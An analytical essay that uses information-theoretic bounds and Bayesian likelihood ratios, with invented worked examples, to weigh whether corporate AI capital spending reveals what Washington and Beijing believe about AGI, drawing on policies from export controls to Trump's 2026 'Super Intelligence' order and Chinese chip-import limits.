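Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, gives a short proof. An observer who learns both policy and spending ends up with the same information whichever comes first, so

*I*(*B*; *P*) + *I*(*B*; *S* | *P*) = *I*(*B*; *S*) + *I*(*B*; *P* | *S*).

The second term on the left is the information spending adds about the belief for someone who already knows the policy, and in the chain it is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative, because learning a new fact never increases uncertainty on average. So *I*(*B*; *P*) is at least as large as *I*(*B*; *S*).

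*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) proves the same result for a quantity with only two values, which fits a government that either believes or does not. The two sides are equal only if an observer could work out from investment everything about the government's policy that bears on its belief.

Company spending is unlikely to reveal a government's belief, because companies have many other reasons to invest. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys results on how much information a noisy link loses. In the simplest case, a link passes on one of two messages and gets it wrong with probability *δ*, so at most (1 − 2*δ*)² of the information survives. If policy called for either expansion or restraint and companies did the opposite 20% of the time, investment would carry at most 36% of the policy's information about the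 government's belief. If published figures then misreported the level of investment 20% of the time, they would carry at most 13%.

In an invented case, an observer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a government believes in AGI. The government adopts a particular support policy 75% of the time if it believes in AGI and 25% of the time if it doesn't. Companies spend heavily 95% of the time when the policy exists and 75% of the time when it doesn't. If the government's belief affects company spending only through this policy, seeing heavy spending should raise the observer's estimate from 30% to about 33%.

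The estimate rises to 56% if the observer learns that the policy exists and falls to about 13% if the observer learns that it does not. Heavy company spending raises the estimate only to 33%, and light spending lowers it to 18%. An observer who sees only the spending has to infer whether the policy exists, so the estimate always falls between the two that knowing the policy would justify. Learning whether the policy exists removes, on average, about 0.16 of the initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty, while seeing the spending removes about 0.012.

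### When the inequality does not hold

The argument works only if a government's belief affects companies solely through policy, *P*. If a minister privately tells chief executives that the state will rescue their companies, the assurance affects investment without appearing in any law. An analyst can solve this by counting private assurances as policy, but then has to find out about them.

A harder problem is that the inequality compares investment with the government's actual policy, but outsiders see only part of that policy. If much of it is secret, company spending could reveal more than the published part does. For example, a sudden rise in orders from military suppliers might be the first visible sign of a classified programme.

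The order of the chain also changes if companies persuade the government. Spending then comes before belief, and policy may come much later or never, so spending could be better evidence than policy for a while. A version of the inequality still holds if spending affects belief only through what officials hear. The chain is then spending → message → belief, and because mutual information is symmetric, as Chodrow points out, the message is at least as informative about the belief as the spending is.

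If companies and officials are reacting to the same AI progress, an observer who knows the government's policy may still learn something about its beliefs from company investment, because investment is evidence of that progress. But the observer could look at the AI systems directly instead.

### How far an observation should move an estimate

None of these connections is certain, so an observer needs to reason with probabilities. Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. Zlotnick observed in *A Theorem for Prediction*, a declassified CIA article, that evidence seldom settles a case and usually just makes one hypothesis or another more or less probable.

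The likelihood ratio measures how far. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × Pr(observation | government believes) ÷ Pr(observation | government does not believe).

A ratio of 1 means that the observation should not change anyone's mind, however dramatic it looks. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to choose between hypotheses. His example is a high temperature, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness it is, because many illnesses cause fever.

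Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that a government believes in AGI, meaning here that it expects AGI within ten years and thinks the consequences will be enormous. The observer puts the probability of heavy company spending on AI at 0.9 if the government believes and 0.8 if it does not. Seeing heavy spending then multiplies the observer's odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125, from 3 to 7 to 3.375 to 7, which raises the probability to about 33%.

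A very large state computing programme is rarer. Its probability might be 0.2 if the government believes and 0.02 if it does not. The first figure is low because many governments that believe would leave the work to companies or fail to find the money. Seeing such a programme would multiply the odds of belief by 10, to 30 to 7, and raise the estimate from 30% to about 81%.

| Observation | Probability if the government believes | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 30% |
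| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy company spending | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 33% |
| No heavy company spending | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Very large state programme | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 81% |
| No such programme | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 26% |

The absence of a state programme lowers the estimate only to 26%, because most governments that believe in AGI in the example would not have one either. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's book, tells analysts to also note what is missing. The steps an enemy has not taken to prepare an attack may matter more than those it has. An absence matters more when the hypothesis strongly predicted the missing thing. Missing preparations are strong evidence against an attack because an army can hardly attack without them, but a government can easily believe in AGI without building its own data centres.

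Secrecy makes the absence of a visible programme even weaker evidence. If every government with such a programme hid it half the time, an outsider who saw none should lower the estimate only to 28%. A visible programme would count for as much as before, because hiding would halve the chance of seeing one among believers and non-believers alike. If only the believers hid theirs half the time, the ratio for a visible programme would fall from 10 to 5.

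### Which probability matters most

The numbers in the example are invented, and a critic could dispute all of them. How strongly a very large programme would indicate belief in AGI depends most on the chance that a government would build one without that belief, which is 2% in the example.

| Chance of a programme if the government believes | Chance if it does not | Estimate after seeing a programme | Estimate after seeing none |
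| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.5% | 94% | 26% |
| 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |
| 20% | 5% | 63% | 27% |
| 20% | 10% | 46% | 28% |
| 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| 40% | 2% | 90% | 21% |
| 80% | 2% | 94% | 8% |

Once someone has seen a programme, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so doubling the 2% lowers the estimate as much as halving the 20%. But a small probability is much easier to get wrong by a factor of two, because few people can say with confidence whether something that has hardly ever happened has a 2% or a 4% chance. Adding two percentage points to the 20% barely changes the estimate, while adding two points to the 2% cuts it from 81% to 68%.

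The 2% is also an average over governments that doubt or ignore AGI for very different reasons. Suppose 80% of them have little interest in AI and a 0.5% chance of building the programme. The other 20% want AI for their armies and industries and have an 8% chance, which makes the average 2%. If the second group made up 60% instead, the average would be 5%, and seeing a programme would justify an estimate of only 63%.

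In ChinaTalk's imaginary debate, the believer treats the Chinese state's chip funds as part of a long commitment to AI, and the sceptic replies that Beijing was interested in facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. Both accept that the commitment exists, but they disagree about how likely it would be without any belief in AGI.

The 20% matters more if there is no programme. The table's last row describes a government that would almost certainly build its own programme if it believed in AGI, perhaps because it has few large technology companies. For that government, the lack of a programme lowers the estimate to 8%. A government that believes in AGI has less reason to build its own programme if companies already supply the computing it wants, so the lack of one is much weaker evidence against belief.

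How much company spending reveals about a government's belief in AGI depends mainly on how likely companies would be to spend heavily if the government did not believe in it. If that probability were 0.5 instead of 0.8, heavy spending would raise the estimate that the government believes to 44%. At 0.9, the estimate would stay at 30%, and above 0.9 it would fall. The probability depends on the state of the market. In a boom, companies build regardless of what officials think. If they kept building through a slump, after customers had left and lenders had withdrawn, an observer would have more reason to suspect government backing.

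The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate, which does not affect the likelihood ratio. Someone who began at 10% would reach 53% after seeing the state programme, and someone who began at 60% would reach 94%, even if they agreed completely about the evidence.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An observer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the observations are independent given whether the government holds the belief. Heavy company spending and the absence of a state programme have a combined ratio of about 0.92, which lowers the estimated probability that the government holds the belief from 30% to 28%. This calculation assumes that company spending doesn't affect whether the state starts a programme, which is doubtful.

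Multiplying the ratios of several companies is a worse mistake, because the companies respond to the same models and customers, and to one another. If ten companies all spent heavily and an observer treated each as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.125, the combined ratio would be about 3.2 and the estimate would reach 58%. But if their spending always moved together, the other nine budgets would add no evidence beyond the first, and the estimate should stay at 33%.

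The arithmetic takes seconds, but analysts have found the probabilities hard to choose in practice. The CIA's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that analysts who tried the method on three problems described their work on the most complex one, the Middle East, as less satisfying and less impressive than the rest. An estimate of 81% that depends on a guessed 2% is no more precise than the guess.

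## Does American company investment show what Washington believes?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta raised their combined capital spending by about two-thirds in 2024, from roughly $150 billion to $250 billion. They kept up roughly that pace in 2025 and plan to exceed it in 2026. Officials' belief in AGI has not risen as steadily. Joe Biden's national security adviser treated very powerful AI within a few years as one serious possibility among several. Two of Donald Trump's advisers then dismissed the idea that it was close, and in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

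### What officials said while spending rose

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed on 24 October, Biden told agencies that AI might continue to become "more powerful and general-purpose". He based this on four trends: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, more training data and companies' growing willingness to invest. The White House therefore based its expectations partly on company investment, so the influence ran from the companies to the government.

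That day, national security adviser Jake Sullivan explained the thinking in a speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). Some experts he had met expected AI to keep improving exponentially and to bring a historic technological shift, perhaps well within the decade. Others thought that progress had levelled off or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, because he thought the government had to be ready for both outcomes.

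In January 2025 a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security. He chose the speed at which AI would transform the world, ahead of China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. He has since said that he took seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years, but did not think it certain even by 2030. An observer could not have inferred this belief in very high stakes and uncertain timing from $250 billion of company spending, which is equally compatible with a government that was sure of AGI and one that had never considered it.

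Trump's election, and whatever he thought about AGI, can explain little of the investment in Stargate, which companies were already planning under Biden. Trump announced the project on his second day in office, but The Christian Science Monitor's *What is Stargate, the $500 billion Trump-supported AI investment project?* pointed out that it dated from 2024 and that building had already started. In March 2024 the technology news site The Information had reported a $100 billion plan by OpenAI and Microsoft for a supercomputer called Stargate. The partners, who had good reason to flatter a new president, gave him credit. Altman told him that AGI could not "get built here" without him, and Masayoshi Son said they would not have gone ahead if Trump had lost, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Trump talked instead about keeping AI development in the United States and helping with electricity,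 according to Fortune (2025).

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan concerns getting American technology into wide use, though the phrase could also describe a race to AGI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". That would be a contest over customers, which could last for decades.

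Sacks was more explicit in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that predictions of a "rapid take-off" had failed. Those predictions held that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind. Instead, he wrote, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another and models were becoming more specialised. He added that the race was dynamic and "this could change", a caveat that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) included.

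Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. His claim was about when AGI will arrive, while Sacks's was mostly about whether being first matters. Someone could agree with Sacks and still expect five American companies to reach AGI together in 2029. In the earlier calculation about building a $100 billion cluster, Krishnan's argument lowers *p*, the chance that AGI arrives in time, and Sacks's lowers *V*, the value of getting there first.

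The blog post *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* complained that this dismissal now seemed to be the official White House position. It also criticized people who ruled out AGI in the very near future and then made policy as if it were decades away. Transformer reports that views inside the administration were divided, which seems more likely than a single position.

| Year | Capital spending of the four companies | What officials said |
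| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | about $250 billion | Sullivan: prepare for both rapid progress and a plateau |
| 2025 | $410 billion | Sacks and Krishnan: no rapid take-off, no imminent AGI |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion planned | Trump: AI is now "Super Intelligence", and the country will not slow down |

Companies order chips and sign leases well in advance, so it might be fairer to compare each year's spending with what officials thought a year earlier. The fit is then worse, because the largest increase, in 2026, corresponds to 2025, when officials were most dismissive. Three years are too few for a statistical test, though, and what officials say is only a rough guide to what they believe. Sacks opposed new safety rules, which gave him a reason to sound doubtful about AGI. In January 2026 he was still warning that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism about the technology, according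 to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

### "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed the order renaming AI on 29 September 2026, after a White House summit with technology executives. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents. A foreign analyst who read only the headline might conclude that Washington thought superintelligence had arrived.

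Trump's order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not show that Washington believes in superintelligence as researchers use the term. Trump wrote that today's systems "increasingly represent" a new era of Super Intelligence, but he gave the term the same legal meaning that "artificial intelligence" already had. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. It would include a program that recommends films, which researchers would not call superintelligent.

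A simpler explanation for the new name is also possible. Hindustan Times reports that Trump wanted to improve the public's opinion of AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that the word "artificial" reminded him of fake news and that the technology was bigger than the industrial revolution. The comparison with the industrial revolution does express a belief about the stakes, though people have said similar things about the internet. A president might choose this name because he expected superintelligence soon or because he wanted voters to accept data centres, so the order should barely change anyone's estimate of what Trump believes.

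A new legal definition could be better evidence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, found that the order changes very little for now because it alters no statute and imposes no duties on private companies. But Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress. If that definition set a threshold, such as outperforming people at most cognitive work, officials would have had to decide what they thought the technology could do. On 28 November, the day of the deadline, Trump claimed on social media that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

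On 4 October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office among its other members. The Force is supposed to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations. The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to work with it. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will organise prosecutions, guard against misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote innovation.

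A government might do all of this for any valuable technology, and committees are easy to set up. Clayton's main job probably matters more, because he oversees the agencies that write intelligence estimates. If those agencies have an official forecast for AGI, he will have read it.

### Permits and federal land

The test for each of Washington's main AI policies is whether officials would have adopted it without expecting AGI.

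Faster permits are the easiest federal support to explain without a belief in AGI. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal approval of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Data centres qualify whether they train frontier models or answer customers' questions, and the order also covers power lines and chip factories. A president who simply wanted jobs and investment would have signed it. The order also can't explain much of the spending, because most data centres are on private land, where state and local officials make many of the decisions.

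Biden's version, signed in his last week in office, is more informative. He told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal sites that companies could lease for data centres able to develop frontier models. Companies would pay for construction, and he wanted the sites running by the end of 2027. The focus on frontier models and the short deadline fit Sullivan's view that the next few years might be decisive, but also an ordinary wish to keep an important industry at home. Sullivan had argued in October that the country risked falling behind without tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of new clean power, and that argument applies to any industry that needs a lot of electricity. Trump revoked Biden's order in July but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites that month.

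### Export controls

In October 2022, the Biden administration broadly limited China's access to advanced chips. Transformer attributes the limits partly to the fear that China would reach AGI first. Export controls cost American companies sales, so a wish for growth cannot explain them. That makes them better evidence of what Washington believes than permits are.

The dates make this hard to establish. Transformer also reports that senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Some of the people behind the controls may have been worried earlier, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. But the administration's public reasons were China's military modernisation and its use of surveillance, and those are enough to explain the controls. Better chips help design weapons and analyse satellite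 images whether or not AGI arrives.

Trump moved policy the other way. He withdrew a Biden rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. That makes sense if the contest is over market share. But the sales would be a strange risk for a government that expected AGI in three years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, because they would give its rival the means to build it first.

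The four companies raised their spending by 64% in the year that ended with this decision. Of Washington's policies, the decision is probably the best evidence of its view of AGI, and it weighs against the conclusion that the spending seems to support.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. Such a guarantee would commit taxpayers to repay lenders if OpenAI could not, which would let it borrow more cheaply. Critics saw a request for a bailout, and Friar withdrew the word "backstop" the same day. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed guarantees for chip factories. A week earlier the company had asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories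 to data centres and AI servers.

Sacks answered the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He had made the same argument in August. It suggests that he didn't expect the leading model to soon leave the others behind, since someone who did would care a great deal about which laboratory survived. But a government that expected AGI soon could still decide that four laboratories were enough, especially since the computers would remain after a data centre's tenant went bankrupt. Bailouts are also unpopular, so Sacks had reason to refuse one whatever he believed about AGI.

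He did want the building to continue. In the same post he promised easier permits and more power generation. Later that month he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk recession. According to CSIS, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 without information-processing equipment and software. That probably overstates the effect, because companies import many of their servers, and imports don't add to GDP. Still, an official who saw such numbers would want to protect the boom whatever the data centres were used for.

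| Policy | A reason that does not require AGI belief | What it suggests about AGI belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster permits, July 2025 | jobs and investment | almost nothing |
| Federal land for frontier data centres, January 2025 | keeping the industry at home | slight evidence for it |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | China's military | slight evidence for it |
| H200 sales to China, December 2025 | revenue and market share | evidence against a race that the first country wins |
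| No guarantee for OpenAI, November 2025 | bailouts are unpopular | slight evidence against it |

### Did the companies persuade the government?

There is plenty of evidence that companies tried to influence Washington. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres. Transformer reports both cases, along with officials' ties to the industry. Krishnan came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the science adviser Michael Kratsios had been a manager at Scale AI, and Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and Palantir.

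Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also each donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Their combined $6 million was about 2.5% of the $239 million the fund raised, so it is unlikely to have bought a policy. Leading the Future, a political committee started by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, has more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

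But officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies to work with the military. Lobbying could also fail. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch, and OpenAI had to turn to private investors.

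The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia called them misguided and a trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed strengthening them. Biden's policy was closer to Anthropic's view, and Trump's is closer to Nvidia's. Since both presidents heard from both sides, their own priorities must have decided much of what they accepted. Groups outside the industry also influenced Biden's officials. Transformer names the research centres CSET and RAND, both funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risk. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the newsletter discloses, so Transformer had no obvious motive to exaggerate this outside influence.

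Some Biden officials seem to have accepted both that AGI could come soon and that China must not get there first. Trump's team kept only the second idea. At the Stargate announcement, Altman talked about AGI while Trump talked about electricity. If companies persuaded Trump's administration of anything, it was mostly that China was a threat and regulation a handicap, and neither idea depends on AGI.

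### September 2026: the laboratories ask for a slower pace

The laboratories and the White House had been drifting apart for some time. In August 2026 Sacks, no longer AI czar, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

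In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. Trump refused, and by the end of the month he had vowed never to "stifle" AI, in the words of an Associated Press headline.

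On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Arnold & Porter lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits how fast a company may develop AI. But the accord shows that the White House was willing to sign a document about models that might break into other computer systems, which is more than Sacks's 2025 posts would have suggested.

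Trump's refusal is little evidence of whether he believes in AGI, because he would be about as likely to refuse either way. Amodei wants to slow down because he thinks very powerful AI is close, but someone who agreed with him about the date could want to speed up, for fear that China would get there first. Someone who thought AI was just a very profitable product would refuse as well. The reasons Trump gave would be a better guide, and they were mainly that restrictions would hold the industry back.

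The episode also shows that company budgets are a poor guide even to what AI executives say they want. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders asked for a slower pace, rent most of their computing, and the companies that own the data centres kept building. The small fall in those companies' combined spending forecast in October came from late deliveries to Microsoft. If the forecast had risen instead, observers could easily have attributed the rise to Trump's enthusiasm.

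### The case for reading belief from capex

Even so, the inference has some support. CSIS argues that expectations of imminent gains from AI have shaped American regulation, infrastructure construction and support for the laboratories, and that betting on AGI has committed the country to an approach that depends on advanced chips and ever larger models. On this view, the investment can be evidence of Washington's beliefs even though companies pay for it, because Washington could have slowed construction with environmental rules, limits on electricity use or antitrust cases, and it chose to help.

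Officials also relied on companies deliberately. Sullivan called it a good thing that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training AI, and the White House memorandum told agencies to encourage private investment. If the government would otherwise have built the computers itself, company spending is in effect a delegated public programme. Supporting data centres is also politically risky. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of people opposed having one near them, so a politician who only wanted to be popular would not support them. In Jervis's terms, that makes support for data centres a little more like an index than a speech is.

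This is good evidence that Washington wants the data centres, but it doesn't show why. A desire for economic growth explains taking the political risk at least as well as a belief in AGI does, because a president would lose more votes in a recession than over an unpopular substation. The investment also doesn't look like a programme that Washington delegated. A government that delegates a programme usually sets its goals and size, whereas Alphabet and Amazon set their own with their shareholders and customers in mind.

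The earlier example assumed a 0.8 probability that companies spend heavily if the government does not expect AGI soon, and a 0.9 probability if it does. Evidence from 2025 suggests the first figure should be nearer to 0.9, though one year cannot settle the number. That year the president's own AI advisers dismissed imminent AGI, and companies spent 64% more than the year before. If the first figure were 0.88, heavy spending would raise a 30% estimate that the government expects AGI soon to about 30.5%, compared with 33% in the example.

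This argument assumes that Sacks and Krishnan meant what they said and that their views influenced Trump. If he privately expected AGI all along, 2025 was not a test of whether company investment shows what Washington believes. His decision to allow H200 chip sales to China makes such a private expectation harder to believe, though he could have expected AGI and still wanted the sales.

A slump in company investment would be a better test. If Amazon and Meta halved their budgets and Washington paid for the missing data centres, it would show that the government wanted the computers for reasons of its own. The closest case so far is the backstop dispute, in which Sacks refused a backstop within a day, but it was a weaker test because OpenAI had not run out of money and investors were still willing to lend.

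## Does Chinese company investment show what Beijing believes?

Beijing has more power over Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance than Washington has over Amazon or Meta, so company budgets are more likely to reflect the government's beliefs about AGI in China than in the United States. But while Chinese officials have often stopped these companies from doing things, there is little sign that they decide how much the companies invest. Officials have pushed hardest for the use of Chinese chips, which a government could want whatever it believed about AGI.

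### How the state influences private companies

The Communist Party has a presence inside all three companies. Its constitution requires any workplace with three or more Party members to form a Party organisation, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. In a state-owned firm such as China Mobile, the Party committee discusses major decisions, including large investments, before the board does. In a private firm, the Party organisation has a smaller role. It checks that the company follows the law and the Party's policies, and it works with the staff. A Party secretary at Tencent can pass messages between the Party and the company but has no formal vote on how many servers Tencent buys.

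State funds have also bought small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of internet companies. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. One of the company's owners was a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary and talks about one at Tencent. These stakes mainly give the state a say over news and video. The parent companies, which set the groups' budgets, are registered in the Cayman Islands and have many foreign shareholders.

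Regulators' instructions work faster. In April 2018 regulators closed a joke-sharing app owned by ByteDance. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised the next day and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Officials often give such instructions privately, and outsiders hear of them from unnamed sources. In these cases, a company's behaviour could reveal more about a government than its published policy does, if someone can tell whether the company was following an instruction or making a business decision.

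The state is also a customer. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collects short expert comments on China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). In one, Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to treat Chinese products as 20% cheaper than their price when public bodies compare bids. The AI company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips because public contracts in effect required it. Sun concludes that the state makes its preferred choices the cheapest for firms, rather than telling them which models to build or which chips to adopt.

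These incentives matter less to a company that sells mostly to the public. Tencent, for example, made 98.3 billion of its 207.3 billion yuan in revenue from games, subscriptions and similar services in the third quarter of 2026. The division that includes its cloud business, along with payments and consumer loans, made 63.7 billion. The incentives also reward the use of Chinese hardware rather than the development of more capable models. Even if a company followed them perfectly, that would show that Beijing wants to depend less on American suppliers, which it could want regardless of when it expects AGI to arrive.

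### The crackdown of 2020–22

In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech days before. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). That summer the government limited children to three hours of online games a week and stopped approving new games for about nine months, which hurt Tencent.

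The crackdown suggests that Beijing did not expect AGI soon, or at least not from these firms, because it would have been reckless to weaken the richest of them if it expected them to produce a decisive technology within a few years. This is weak evidence, because hardly any government expected AGI soon in 2021. Officials were also targeting consumer lending, monopolies and children's screen time, and they left AI research largely alone. They may have expected state laboratories to do the important work. Beijing's city government had backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020, just before the crackdown began.

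The crackdown also changed how later company budgets should be read. Reuters' *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025), a commentary, argues that companies "bruised" by it are likely to obey when officials warn against disorderly competition and following the crowd. Policymakers were giving such warnings about AI in 2025 because they feared the kind of overcapacity that had hit solar panels and electric cars. A modest budget may therefore show only that a company is wary of its regulators, not what those regulators think of AGI.

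It is hard to tell how much investment the crackdown prevented. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, a translation and commentary by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, covers a Chinese article that compared seven Chinese internet companies with the four American giants. The Chinese companies' capital spending was a sixth of the Americans' in 2020 and a tenth in 2024. The crackdown fell within those years, but so did the American chip controls and the boom that followed ChatGPT. The comparison also leaves out ByteDance, probably the largest Chinese spender.

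### Xi's meeting and Alibaba's pledge

On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping met a group of entrepreneurs that included Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek. Three days later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors about its three-year spending plan, and on 24 February the company said the plan totalled 380 billion yuan. The timing alone does not show that Xi asked for the spending.

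A company can hardly plan three years of data centres in a week, though it can choose when to announce them. DeepSeek had also released its R1 model on 20 January, and the model's quality surprised investors, officials and rival companies. R1 gave Xi a reason to invite Liang and Alibaba a reason to build, so the closeness in time of the two events is much weaker evidence of a direct link between them.

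The meeting had little to do with AGI. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, the best seats went to hardware makers such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD, and the message was that the Party supported private business and the crackdown was over. The believer replied that Huawei designs China's AI chips. Liang also met Premier Li Qiang that winter, reportedly to discuss the government's annual work report. The report promised wide use of large models and AI in phones and computers, but not a national AGI programme.

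If Xi had told the companies to invest, the others at the meeting should have followed. Tencent said it would spend a "low teens" percentage of its revenue on capital assets in 2025, up from under 5% two years earlier, but it spent only about 79 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of its revenue. Tencent may have ignored Xi, but more plausibly he gave no such order. The meeting most likely reassured companies that the state would not punish them for growing. The economy was weak, so Beijing had a good reason to reassure them whatever it thought about AGI, and it passed a law to protect private companies that April.

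### Discouraging Nvidia purchases

In August 2025 Chinese officials advised companies against buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The Financial Times reported that in September the Cyberspace Administration told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip. After Trump agreed in December to allow sales of the stronger H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings. The H200 limits are the most informative of the three episodes, because Beijing was turning down computing power that its companies wanted.

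An invented example shows what that choice implies about timing. Suppose foreign chips would give China 100 units of new computing power every year. Chinese chips would give 40 units in the first year, growing by 50% a year as the extra orders helped factories improve. For simplicity, suppose also that Chinese factories would not improve if China bought foreign chips. The last column shows what happens if Washington cuts off the foreign chips after two years and China has to start from 40 units then.

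| Year | Foreign chips, total so far | Chinese chips, total so far | Foreign chips, cut off after year 2, total so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 300 | 190 | 240 |
| 4 | 400 | 325 | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 528 | 390 |

A government that expected a decisive race to end in year 3 would buy the foreign chips, even if it feared a cut-off, while one that expected the race to last five years or more would do better with Chinese chips. Beijing's choice of Chinese chips therefore suggests that it was not planning for AGI by about 2028. The choice is still consistent with Beijing expecting AGI in the 2030s or thinking that the stakes are enormous.

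Beijing may have had other reasons to refuse the H20. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. A government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power might be especially unwilling to train it on chips that a rival could track or disable. Beijing may also have been bargaining. Refusing the weaker chips gave Washington a reason to offer better ones, because Sacks's argument for selling chips was that China would otherwise build its own. Washington offered better chips four months later.

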